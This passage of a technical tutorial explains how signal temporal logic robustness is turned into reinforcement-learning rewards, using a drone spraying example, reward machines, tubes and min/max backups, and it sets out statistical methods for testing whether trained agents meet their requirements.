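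If the drone sprays field 2 first, its deliveries might be 0, 450, 450 and 450 to field 2 and 0, 0, 400 and 850 to field 3. B holds only at the last checkpoint, and A's lowest margin before then is −150, so the robustness of "A until B" is −150. The original spraying rule gives both flights a score of 50, because both end with 450 and 850 units.

STL attaches a time window to each temporal operator. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a vehicle that must visit regions A and B every 3 minutes during a 10-minute mission. This means that at every moment from minute 0 to minute 7, the vehicle must reach both A and B within the next 3 minutes. For each starting time, each region has a score, which is the maximum robustness of being in that region over the next 3 minutes. The robustness of the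 whole requirement is the lowest score across both regions and all starting times.

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) makes time windows optional. Its truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) is defined for finite trajectories of any length. In the paper's example, a robot has to put a beer in the fridge. Exactly how long it takes to open the door doesn't matter, and a badly chosen time limit could make a feasible task impossible for the robot's motors.

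### Reaching a goal and staying there

Li, Vasile and Belta trained a simulated three-jointed arm whose tip had to reach a goal, stay there and avoid two obstacles. Let d_g be the tip's distance from the goal, d₁ and d₂ its distances from the obstacles' centres, and r₁ and r₂ the obstacles' radii. The formula is

eventually always (d_g < 0.2), and always (d₁ > r₁ and d₂ > r₂).

Replacing each operator with its minimum or maximum gives the robustness:

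ρ = min( max over t of [ min over t′ ≥ t of (0.2 − d_g(t′)) ], min over t of min(d₁(t) − r₁, d₂(t) − r₂) ).

The part about the goal equals 0.2 − d_g at the last step of the run. Whatever starting time t the maximum selects, the minimum includes the last step, so no starting time can score higher than the last step alone. An arm that wanders for 199 steps and arrives on the 200th gets the same score as one that arrives early and stays. A designer who wants the arm to stay has to use a window, for example "eventually, for 50 steps in a row".

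Li, Vasile and Belta compared this score with two hand-made rewards. One gave 5 points for being at the goal and −2 for being inside an obstacle. The other subtracted a multiple of the distance to the goal and added a multiple of the distances to the obstacles, with the multiples chosen by a grid search. On this task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. On a harder task, with three goals to visit in a fixed order and three obstacles, robustness did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the points reward.

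The comparison used four random seeds and scored every agent by its robustness, which favours the agents trained on that measure. To forbid revisiting goals, the harder formula requires that whenever the arm is at a goal, it is never there again from the next step on. Read literally, this also prohibits staying at a goal for two consecutive steps.

They also trained a real two-armed robot, a Baxter, to put bread in a toaster. After training on robustness, it succeeded in all ten trials, while a hand-tuned reward failed to teach it when to open the gripper. They had to rescale the gripper's margins to match the others, because shadowing can otherwise make the agent work only on a part with unusually large numbers.

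The paper's toaster formula contains an error of the kind described in the section on sign conventions. "Never touch the table or the toaster" should be encoded with the smaller of the two margins, but the printed formula uses the larger. Since the gripper can't be in both places at once, a program that followed the printed formula would never penalise a collision.

### Two obstacles to learning

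Li, Vasile and Belta's learning algorithm runs a batch of trajectories and moves the policy towards those with high scores, so it needs only one number per trajectory. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms need a reward after every step and choose each action based only on the current state. Robustness doesn't meet these requirements because it scores a whole trajectory and can depend on earlier states.

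The right action can depend on history. Suppose a drone must visit fields 2 and 3 at least once every three minutes and is now halfway between them. It can't choose where to go next from its position alone, because the right choice depends on which field it visited last.

Robustness is also not a sum of step rewards, so an agent that maximises the sum of the margins can choose a run that violates the requirement. Suppose one run has margins of 5, 5 and −1, and another has margins of 1, 1 and 1. For "always", robustness is the smallest margin, which is −1 for the first run and 1 for the second, so only the second complies. But the first run has the larger sum, 9 compared with 3.

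### Longer states and a reward for each step

Aksaray and colleagues handle history by adding past positions to the state. Their formulas have the form "always φ" or "eventually φ", where φ is a requirement with a limited window. The state contains the last τ positions, where τ is one more than the number of steps in φ's window. For "visit A and B within 2 steps", τ is 3, so three consecutive positions are enough to calculate the margin r of φ. The robustness of the whole run is the minimum of these margins for "always φ" and the maximum for "eventually φ".

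Applying log-sum-exp over time to that minimum or maximum, then dropping the logarithm and the factor 1/β, leaves a sum of exponentials. The agent receives exp(βr) after each step for an "eventually" formula and −exp(−βr) for an "always" formula. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these rewards. A variant for maximizing the probability of success instead of the average robustness replaces r with 1 if φ holds and 0 if it fails.

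Their theorem states that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most (1/β) × ln(T − τ + 2), where T is the length of the run. With T = 14, τ = 3 and β = 50, the bound is about 0.05.

Aksaray and colleagues tested both versions on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two regions, and where each move had a 7 percent chance of going astray. After 2,000 practice runs, the agent trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6 percent of test runs, and the agent trained on the probability of success did so in 73.2 percent. They attribute the gap to the partial credit that robustness gives. The 1-or-0 score is the same for a near miss and a complete failure, so an agent trained on it has to find a successful pattern largely by chance.

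### What is lost with the logarithm

The proof of the theorem drops the logarithm on the grounds that a larger sum always has a larger logarithm. This step is valid when a policy always produces the same trajectory. When outcomes are random, the agent maximises the average of the sums, and the policy with the highest average sum need not have the highest average logarithm.

With the 1-or-0 score and β = 50, the reward for an "always" formula is practically 0 for a step where φ holds and exactly −1 for a step where it fails, so the agent minimises the average number of failing steps per run. A policy that fails for one step in every run averages −1, and a policy that fails for ten steps in 20 percent of runs and never in the others averages −2. Training therefore selects the first policy, which breaks the formula in every run, over the second, which satisfies it in 80 percent of runs, even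 though the theorem bounds the loss at about 0.05.

With graded margins, the "eventually" reward encourages risk-taking. At β = 5, a guaranteed margin of 1 is worth exp(5), or about 148. A 10 percent chance of a margin of 3, with a margin of 0 otherwise, is worth about 327,000, even though its average margin is 0.3. The "always" reward instead makes the agent very cautious, because low margins dominate the average.

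A smaller β reduces these distortions of graded margins but makes log-sum-exp a worse approximation. A larger β makes the rewards enormous, with one good step of an "eventually" task worth about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 50. Aksaray and colleagues acknowledge that large values slow learning.

### Replacing the history with flags

With 36 grid cells and τ = 6, there are more than two billion combinations of cells, but only about 900,000 are possible histories because the agent moves one cell at a time. Venkataraman and colleagues replaced the history with one flag for each part of the formula. For "visit A within the window", the flag is set to 1 when the agent is in A and counts down to 0 after it leaves. For "stay in A throughout the window", the flag counts up while the agent is in A and drops to 0 when it leaves.

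The table shows what this saves on a patrolling task with 36 cells and nine actions. An entry is one combination of state and action whose value the agent has to learn.

| τ | Entries with flags | Entries with histories | Training with flags | Training with histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,916 | 17,000 | 6 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 5 | 8,100 | 1,000,000 | 18 minutes | 290 minutes |
| 6 | 11,664 | 8,100,000 | 24 minutes | out of memory |

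The agents with flags satisfied the formula in 68, 82 and 84 percent of test runs for the three values of τ. Their step reward also drops the logarithm, so the objection above applies. The flags record only whether and when a part of the formula held, not by how much, so this method can't train agents on graded robustness.

The paper swaps the minimum and the maximum in the update rule for the flags, so anyone implementing them should check it. With the rule as printed and τ = 3, the countdown after a visit would go from 1 straight to 0, and the record of the visit would be lost after one step.

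### The formula as a constraint beside a reward

In the methods described so far, satisfying the formula is the agent's only aim. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) treats the formula as a constraint on an agent with another objective. Its simulated two-wheeled robot has to save fuel while visiting two regions at least once every 100 steps. The agent receives an ordinary reward for fuel and a separate one for the formula, built from the 1-or-0 score. The formula rewards must total more than a threshold, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces this.

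Early in training, the robot rarely satisfies the formula, so the multiplier climbs and the agent soon ignores fuel. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore train in two phases. The agent learns only from the formula reward for the first 300,000 steps, and then they add the fuel reward and the multiplier for another 300,000. On the visiting task, this brought the formula reward close to the threshold much sooner. On a second task, where the robot had to enter one of the regions and stay there for 50 consecutive steps, agents that skipped the first phase stayed far below the threshold throughout training.

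The state again includes flags, adapted to neural networks. With them, the network for the visiting task needs five inputs instead of 300 (three coordinates for each of the last 100 steps). Agents that received all 300 inputs did not improve. The reduction is greatest when the windows of all the parts end at the same time, because otherwise the agent also needs some of its recent positions as inputs.

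An agent can meet the threshold without satisfying the formula. The visiting task had a threshold of −40 and a discount factor of 0.99. Since each failing step subtracts 1 before discounting, an agent could fail at each of the first 50 steps and still meet the threshold. Failures from step 500 to step 900 would subtract only about 0.65 in total. The designer therefore has to measure the success rate separately, as Ikemoto and Ushio did.

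### Reward machines

A flag records the timing of one event. For a task with several stages, the designer can use a reward machine, a small state machine that runs alongside the environment and tracks the current stage. Specified events trigger transitions between stages, and each transition has a reward. The agent sees the current stage as part of its state, so the reward depends only on what it can observe.

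*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas as the events. In the middle of a run, a formula's robustness is often undecided. After checkpoint 1 of the first flight above, for example, "eventually field 3 receives at least 800" has a robustness of at least −500, but later deliveries could raise it. The paper's program therefore calculates the lowest and highest values the robustness can still take. A transition can fire as soon as the lowest value passes a threshold.

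One of their tasks is a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key and open a door. The machine has three stages: no key, key, and door open. They trained five agents with the machine and five without it on each grid size. On a 12-by-12 grid, the average reward was 0.979 with the machine and 0.197 without it. One success and four complete failures would produce the standard deviation of 0.440 for the agents without the machine, so the machine seems to have raised the number of successful agents from one to all five. On a 7-by-7 grid, both methods scored 0.97. The machine also rewards picking up the key, which the ordinary reward doesn't, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of remembering the stage from that of an intermediate reward.

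Intermediate rewards can also lead an agent to stop partway through a task. In another task, a cart balancing a pole had to move to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. It earned 1 point per step at the start, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some agents went to A and stayed there, collecting 2 points per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ends the run when the cart has spent 300 consecutive steps on the left, counting from some moment between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached a total of about 3,000 points, while some runs without the second machine stayed at around 800.

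### Machines that keep time

A diagram with a fixed number of stages can't handle every timed requirement. For example, "Whenever the robot leaves the region, it must return within 1 second" can create a new deadline at any moment. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a machine that starts a new clock for each deadline and keeps the running clocks in a list that the agent can see.

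The machine includes a form of robustness as well. It treats each comparison as if the measurement were noisy, so a position just inside a boundary counts as inside with a probability only a little above one half. The paper works through an example in which the robot must, from some point on, return to the region between 3 and 5 within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The agent itself decides when "from some point on" begins, and here it does so at the first step. The machine then divides a total weight of 1 among the possible situations:

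| Position | Watching for exits | Clock running | Returned in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At 3.1, the robot is 0.1 inside the region and counts as inside with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 represents a possible exit. Half of it starts a clock and the other half stays in the "watching" column to track further exits, because the formula requires both. At 5.0, on the boundary, each comparison succeeds with probability 0.5. At 3.8, the robot is firmly inside, but one clock has reached 1.2, so its weight of 0.1 counts as too late. The reward is 0.1 times the weight in the "watching" and "returned" columns.

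With suitable discounting, the highest possible return is 1, and Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy that achieves it satisfies the formula with probability 1. They avoid maximising average robustness because a policy that does extremely well in a few runs can have a high average even if it fails in many others.

They tested the machine in five simulated environments. The agent had to visit a target on one side and then a target on the other, always stay within safe limits, and return to the centre within 30 steps of any visit. The return rule applies only after a visit, so an agent could satisfy it by never visiting a target, but the requirement to visit both targets prevents this. The competing agents saw the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements, or used a neural network with its own memory.

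With the machine, agents satisfied the full formula in all or nearly all test runs. The competing methods did much worse when the task included the 30-step deadline. Without the deadline, they were competitive in one of the five environments. However, their agents received the current robustness as a reward after every step, and their algorithm added these rewards up. Such a sum can favour the wrong behaviour, as the example with margins of 5, 5 and −1 shows, so their poor results may come from the reward as much as from the memory.

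When Bozkurt and colleagues removed the simulated noise and used yes-or-no comparisons, agents satisfied the formula about as often but with smaller margins. The main limitation is the length of the list, which they set at 50 clocks. Once the list is full, the machine counts any new deadline as missed.

### Following a tube

Another way to avoid tracking history is to plan the timing before training. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first construct a tube, a region of permitted states that moves and changes shape over time. The construction ensures that any trajectory which stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The agent then needs to know only its current state and the time. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is

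k × (r(t) − distance from c(t)),

where k is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the tube, highest at the centre and negative outside.

Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole and a simulated spacecraft. Constructing a tube took between one second and one minute, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. An existing controller that calculates its commands directly from the tube needs no training, but on the spacecraft it called for more force than the actuators could supply. The trained agent stayed within the limit. They show example trajectories but report no success rates.

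For box-shaped tubes, the reward adds up a separate margin for each dimension, so a large margin in the pole's angle can offset a violation in the cart's position. The rewards also add up over time, so a long stay near the centre can make up for a short exit. The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds. Jagabathula and colleagues present its smooth return as an advantage over controllers that break down at the boundary, but acknowledge that even a brief exit could cause a collision in safety-critical settings.

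The tube also fixes in advance which alternative the agent takes wherever the formula contains an "or". The spacecraft, for example, had to pass through one of two separate regions between seconds 7 and 8. Because every trajectory in the tube has to satisfy the formula, in practice the tube leads through only one of them, and the agent never learns whether the other would have been easier. If the program that builds the tube doesn't account for how fast the robot can move, the tube may also require a manoeuvre that the robot can't perform.

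### Rewarding changes in robustness

A designer can also obtain step rewards that add up to the exact robustness, without log-sum-exp. After each step, the program calculates the robustness of the run so far and pays the agent the change since the previous step. For "always", the robustness so far is the lowest margin to date:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
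| Lowest so far | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Reward | 5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The rewards add up to −1, the robustness of the whole run. The agent's state must include the lowest margin so far, because a margin of −1 would bring no penalty if the run had already reached −1. This adds one number to the state instead of a history of τ positions. "A until B" needs two extra numbers, A's lowest margin so far and the best result so far. Formulas with nested windows need more, because old measurements eventually drop out of a window.

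These rewards remain correct when outcomes are random, since the average total reward equals the average robustness. But with a discount factor below 1, the total no longer exactly equals the robustness, and a late violation lowers the total less than an early one.

The method also inherits shadowing, but between moments instead of fields. In an "always" task, an agent that makes a bad mistake at the start gets no further reward or penalty until it does something even worse, so it learns little from the rest of the run.

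### Learning rules with minima and maxima

Instead of changing the reward to fit the algorithm, researchers can change the algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the value of a state with a calculation called a backup, which adds the current reward to the value of the next state. For requirements about time, the sum can give way to the operators of the formula itself:

- Always A: value = min(A's margin now, value of the next state).
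- Eventually B: value = max(B's margin now, value of the next state).
- A until B: value = max(B's margin now, min(A's margin now, value of the next state)).

The calculation for the flight that sprays field 2 first runs backwards from the end. At checkpoint 3, the value is B's margin, 50. At checkpoint 2, A's margin is −150 and B's is −400, so the value is max(−400, min(−150, 50)) = −150. At checkpoint 1, it is max(−800, min(−150, −150)) = −150.

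At take-off, A's margin is 300 and B's is −800. If the drone heads for field 2, the next state has a value of −150, so the value at take-off is max(−800, min(300, −150)) = −150. If it follows the first flight, the next state has a value of 50, so the value at take-off is max(−800, min(300, 50)) = 50. The agent therefore chooses the first flight, and both values match the robustness calculated from the complete trajectories.

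These backups have a difficulty that ordinary ones with a discount avoid. Suppose an agent can stay forever in a state with a margin of 5. The correct value for "always" is 5, but the equation value = min(5, value) holds for every number up to 5. If the agent starts with an estimate of −2, the backup leaves it at −2. Mixing in a little of the current margin solves this:

value = (1 − γ) × margin now + γ × min(margin now, value of the next state).

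In the example, 5 is now the only solution. However, distant violations count for less. If the margin is 5 for k steps and then −3 permanently, the value is 5 − 8γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive when the violation is at least 47 steps away, so the agent would rate a state as safe even though a violation is inevitable. Raising γ towards 1 during training reduces the error.

Randomness causes a different error. Suppose "always" has a margin of 1 now, 5 at the next step, and then either 5 or −3 with equal probability. The next step's value is the average of 5 and −3, which is 1, so the backup for the current step gives min(1, 1) = 1. But half of all runs fail, and the true average robustness is (1 − 3)/2 = −1. The backup averages over future outcomes before taking the minimum with the current margin, so a good outcome can offset a bad one. Including the lowest margin so far in the state corrects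 this, as it does for rewards based on changes in robustness.

Value functions learned in this way can sometimes be combined to handle larger formulas. Suppose an agent has learned one value function for "eventually serve field 1" and another for "eventually serve field 3". In an environment without randomness, the value of achieving at least one of them is exactly the larger of the two values. The agent can therefore train on each alternative separately and, in each starting state, follow the policy with the larger value.

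An agent can also learn to meet requirements in sequence. To serve field 1 and later field 3, it first learns the value of reaching field 3 from every state. It then trains on "eventually", using the smaller of field 1's margin and the learned value as the margin at each step. This teaches it to serve field 1 at a place and time from which it can still reach field 3.

When two requirements are joined by "and", the smaller of their values is only an upper limit on the value of the combined requirement. A drone with enough battery for one field may have positive values for serving field 1 and for serving field 3, but no flight serves both, and the agent has to train on the combined requirement to learn this.

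## Checking that the trained agent meets the requirement

The penalty has often fallen close to zero by the end of training. The designer still has to test whether the agent obeys the rule, and the penalty is a poor measure of that.

### Why the penalty can't be the test

The size of a penalty depends on its encoding. For the trial policy, the minimum of the two violations is 150, their product is 45,000, and the minimum after dividing by the thresholds is 0.375. If a multiplier sets the weight, the penalty can also fall just because the multiplier fell.

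An average penalty does not show how often the agent fails or how badly. Suppose the spraying rule has to hold on every flight and the average violation is 3 units. The drone may break the rule by 3 units on every flight, which the farmer would hardly notice, or by 300 units on one flight in 100 and not at all on the rest.

Averaging signed scores can rank a policy that sometimes violates the requirement above one that always meets it. A policy with a margin of 1 in 80 percent of its runs and −0.1 (a violation) in the rest averages 0.78, while a policy with a margin of 0.5 in every run averages 0.5.

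Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) prove in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* that if failing runs never score above zero, the share of successful runs is at least the average score divided by the highest possible score. With a highest score of 1, the averages guarantee success rates of at least 78 percent for the first policy and 50 percent for the second, although the second policy never fails.

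Average robustness alone doesn't show how many runs succeeded, so Bozkurt and colleagues also report the share of successful runs. They set negative robustness to zero before averaging, which hides how badly a run failed. The best possible score in their tasks is 1.5, so an average of 0.75 could mean that every run succeeded with a score of 0.75, or that half scored 1.5 and the other half failed. They also apply a maximum filter to their learning curves, which replaces each result with the best one nearby. This makes the curves easier to read, but it can hide a policy that keeps switching between success and failure.

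### A test procedure

A better test returns to the rule as the designer first wrote it:

1. Freeze the policy and remove the penalties. Keep any memory that the agent needs, such as flags or multipliers that form part of its state.
2. Run the agent from fresh starting conditions that resemble real use. Let it choose actions as it will in use, since a policy that samples its actions can fail more often than one that always takes the most probable action.
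3. For each run, use the simulator's own record to decide whether the original formula is true or false.
4. Record the result for every clause, every alternative and every "if" condition, along with the reward before penalties.
5. Repeat the test for several agents from separate training runs, and report each agent's result as well as the average.

The next table gives invented results for two drones that each flew 300 times under a per-flight version of the spraying rule.

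| Field 2 above 300 | Field 3 at least 800 | Rule | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Holds | 291 | 24 |
| No | Yes | Holds | 9 | 61 |
| Yes | Yes | Holds | 0 | 215 |
| Yes | No | Fails | 0 | 0 |

Both drones have a perfect record, but drone A never sprayed field 2 heavily, so its flights don't show whether it would then supply field 3.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) plots the robustness of every run for six robot policies under a rule about the height of the robot's tip during contact. Most runs score either about 80 or about 0. One policy scores about 80 in most runs because it tends not to make contact. Its average robustness would therefore be misleadingly high, and counting contacts would show why.

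For a task with several stages, the designer can measure each stage separately. If three stages succeed 95, 90 and 50 percent of the time when the agent reaches them, the whole task succeeds 43 percent of the time, and most failures occur in the last stage. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a program that finds and revises weak stages automatically. It splits a task into steps from one region to another, estimates how often the agent completes each step, and rewrites the steps that fall below a chosen success rate. In an example with nine rooms, one region on the route included a trap from which the agent could not recover, and the program redefined the region to exclude the trap.

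Every run that satisfies the rewritten task also satisfies the original one, but an agent may fail the stricter rewritten version and still do what the designer asked. The final test should therefore use the original formula.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent breaks its rule in 1 percent of runs. Its probability of completing 300 independent runs without a violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. An agent that breaks the rule more often is even less likely to do so. After 300 runs without a violation, the designer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true violation rate is below about 1 percent.

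For n clean runs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single violation in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. For a limit of 1 percent with one violation, the designer needs to have planned a test of 473 runs. Repeating the 300-run test until one has no violations doesn't work, because an agent with a true violation rate of 1 percent has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The same problem arises if the designer tests ten agents and keeps one that had no violations, so the chosen agent needs a new test on fresh runs.

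The runs must also be independent. If neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, 300 flights from the same starting point are identical, so they count as one run. The limit applies only to the conditions in the test, so it doesn't cover winds that the simulator never produces.

An if-then rule needs its own failure rate, calculated only from the runs in which the condition held. Drone B supplied field 3 on all 215 flights when it sprayed field 2 heavily, so we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on such flights is below about 1.4 percent.

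To judge whether the training method is reliable, a designer has to count training runs instead of flights. If ten training runs all produce good agents, the same formula only shows that fewer than 26 percent of training runs produce bad ones. Testing the same ten agents on more flights can't lower this figure.

### When the rule concerns averages

Zhang and colleagues score the spraying rule on average deliveries, so a violation of 0.0 in their results doesn't limit how often the drone oversprays field 2 and undersupplies field 3 in a single flight. One such flight also isn't evidence that the agent fails the requirement.

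To test this version, the designer estimates the averages and their uncertainty. Suppose field 2 receives an average of 280 units over 300 flights, with a standard deviation of 250 between flights. The standard error is 250/√300, or about 14.4, and the 95 percent upper limit on the true average is 280 + 1.645 × 14.4, or about 304. This is above 300, so the test doesn't yet establish that the true average is at most 300. If 500 flights gave the same average and standard deviation, the upper limit would be about 298, which would be low enough to establish it.

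Rules joined by "or" need stricter tests than rules joined by "and". If the designer accepts an "or" rule as soon as either alternative passes its test, there are two chances of a false pass. Testing each alternative at 97.5 percent confidence keeps the total risk of a false pass at or below 5 percent. For an "and" rule, every part has to pass, so 95 percent confidence for each part is enough.

### A common score for different rewards

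Researchers who compare rewards need a measure that doesn't depend on any one reward's scale. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, define one for tasks with safety, target and comfort requirements. HPRS is their name for the ranked reward described earlier, but they use a simpler formula to assess a finished run:

F = S + ½T + ¼C.

S is 1 if every safety requirement holds throughout the run and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the agent achieves the target and 0 otherwise. C is the share of steps on which a comfort requirement holds, averaged over all the comfort requirements.

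An unsafe run can score at most ½ + ¼ = 0.75, so any run that scores at least 1 was safe. A safe run that misses the target can score at most 1.25, so any run that scores at least 1.5 was safe and reached the target.

The certificate applies to a single run, not to an average over runs. If a share s of the runs is safe, the average of F can be as high as 1.75s + 0.75(1 − s) = 0.75 + s. An average of 1.5 therefore guarantees only that at least 75 percent of the runs were safe. The learning curves in the 2021 version by Berducci and colleagues plot averages against a line that marks success, so a curve can be above the line even if some runs crashed.

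Their separate counts of safe and successful runs are more informative. They trained ten agents with each reward and tested each agent in 50 runs. In the table, the first number is the percentage of runs that were safe, and the second is the percentage that were safe and achieved the target.

| Reward | Driving alone | Following a car | Moon lander | Walker | Walker with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
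| Designed by hand | 74 / 74 | 97 / 97 | 98 / 72 | 99 / 99 | 84 / 29 |
| Robustness of the whole run | 38 / 32 | 94 / 12 | 92 / 0 | 96 / 45 | 98 / 0 |
| Robustness of recent steps | 0 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 51 / 49 | 21 / 0 | 55 / 0 |
| Sum, equal weights | 99 / 69 | 74 / 73 | 91 / 91 | 40 / 40 | 7 / 3 |
| Sum, weights 1, ½ and ¼ | 96 / 75 | 82 / 81 | 94 / 91 | 43 / 43 | 6 / 3 |
| HPRS | 97 / 73 | 100 / 99 | 91 / 91 | 96 / 96 | 85 / 85 |

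On the walker with obstacles, the agents trained on whole-run robustness were the safest, at 98 percent, but none of their runs reached the end of the field. A report on safety alone would have ranked them first. Berducci and colleagues attribute such failures to one requirement masking the others. The two weighted sums matched HPRS on the lander but did badly on both walkers.

HPRS came within five points of the best success rate on all of the original five tasks. The later article adds three tasks. On one of these, which uses a humanoid robot, HPRS succeeded in 74 percent of runs and the hand-designed reward in 99 percent. Berducci and colleagues describe HPRS as within 5 percent of the best method on every task, but this holds only for the scores that also weight each success by comfort, where HPRS leads on the humanoid by 28 to 23.

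If all 500 of HPRS's car-following runs were safe, the average rate of unsafe runs across those ten agents is below about 0.6 percent. For any one agent, with only 50 runs, the limit is 5.8 percent. The published table also doesn't show how much results varied between agents, so the hand-designed reward's 74 percent on the driving task could mean that every agent crashes in about a quarter of its runs, or that two or three agents crash nearly every time and the others are reliable.

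Each clause should be reported separately, because the comfort score C can rise even when the agent satisfies one of the clauses less often. When Berducci and colleagues added the comfort requirements to the driving reward, C rose from 0.40 to 0.57. The car stayed below its maximum speed 99 percent of the time, up from 36 percent, but it stayed above its minimum speed only 48 percent of the time, down from 89 percent.

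### More recent comparisons

*TGPO* (2025) compares rewards for timed tasks by the share of test runs that satisfy the formula. In its simplest environment, a point moving in a plane, agents trained on robustness alone succeeded 11.7 percent of the time, averaged over ten tasks and seven training runs. Adding a penalty for entering forbidden regions raised this to 46.9 percent, and adding a reward for closeness to the next goal raised it to 84.6 percent. With the full reward, agents succeeded 89.0 percent of the time.

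Success also depended on what information the agent had. With the reward that gave 84.6 percent success, the rate fell to 47.5 percent when the agent lost the flags that recorded its progress, and to 11.4 percent when it also lost the clock. None of the tasks contained an "or", so the experiment doesn't help a designer choose how to encode one.

In its comparison with other methods, *TGPO* gave each competing agent ten attempts from every starting point and counted only the attempt with the highest robustness. An agent that succeeds in 20 percent of independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so the competitors' scores overstate their reliability. TGPO's own agents had one attempt, which makes their lead more convincing.

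Krsmanović and Finkbeiner compared six methods, training each 20 times and testing each resulting agent 100 times. In a patrol task on a grid, agents rewarded for increases in robustness always succeeded, while agents rewarded only for finishing never did. The robustness reward did far better here than in the other two studies, probably because the task was small and the reward arrived at every step. But when an agent had to reach a goal in continuous space while avoiding hazards, the same reward had a success rate of 0 percent. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's own method, which trains on parts of the formula before the whole, reached 64 percent.

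Their results also show why the spread between training runs matters. When the agent had to reach a goal on a grid with obstacles, agents trained with the finish-only reward had an average success rate of 0.38 ± 0.11. If 0.11 is the standard error, as in the paper's learning curves, the standard deviation between agents is about 0.49, nearly the largest possible with that average. Almost every agent must then have succeeded either nearly always or hardly ever. A designer who uses this reward can therefore train several agents and keep a good one. Training several would not help if every agent succeeded 38 percent of the time.

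### Finding the cause of a failure

A failed test is easier to diagnose if the designer logged how much each part of the formula was violated during training, its multiplier, and its share of the total penalty. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's program divides each run into segments, matches them to the parts of the formula, and computes a robustness for each part. The part that most often has the lowest robustness is the best one to check first.

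If one part supplies nearly all of the logged penalty, the designer can rescale the parts. *Video2STL* (2026) divides each formula's robustness by a typical value from reference data and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. It rewards the agent with the average of these scores. That average can be positive even when one formula fails, so the designer still needs the true-or-false test.

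| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops while one part stays violated | Shadowing | Replace the maximum with a sum, resume training, and see whether the other parts improve |
| The policy alternates between alternatives | Multiplier oscillation or changing selection | Fix the multipliers and the selected alternative, and see whether the switching stops |
| The agent pursues one alternative and never meets it | Unattainable alternative | Train on that alternative alone, without the task reward |
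| The condition never arises | Vacuous satisfaction | Start some runs with the condition already true |
| One large-unit term dominates | Mismatched scales | Divide each violation by its threshold and retrain |
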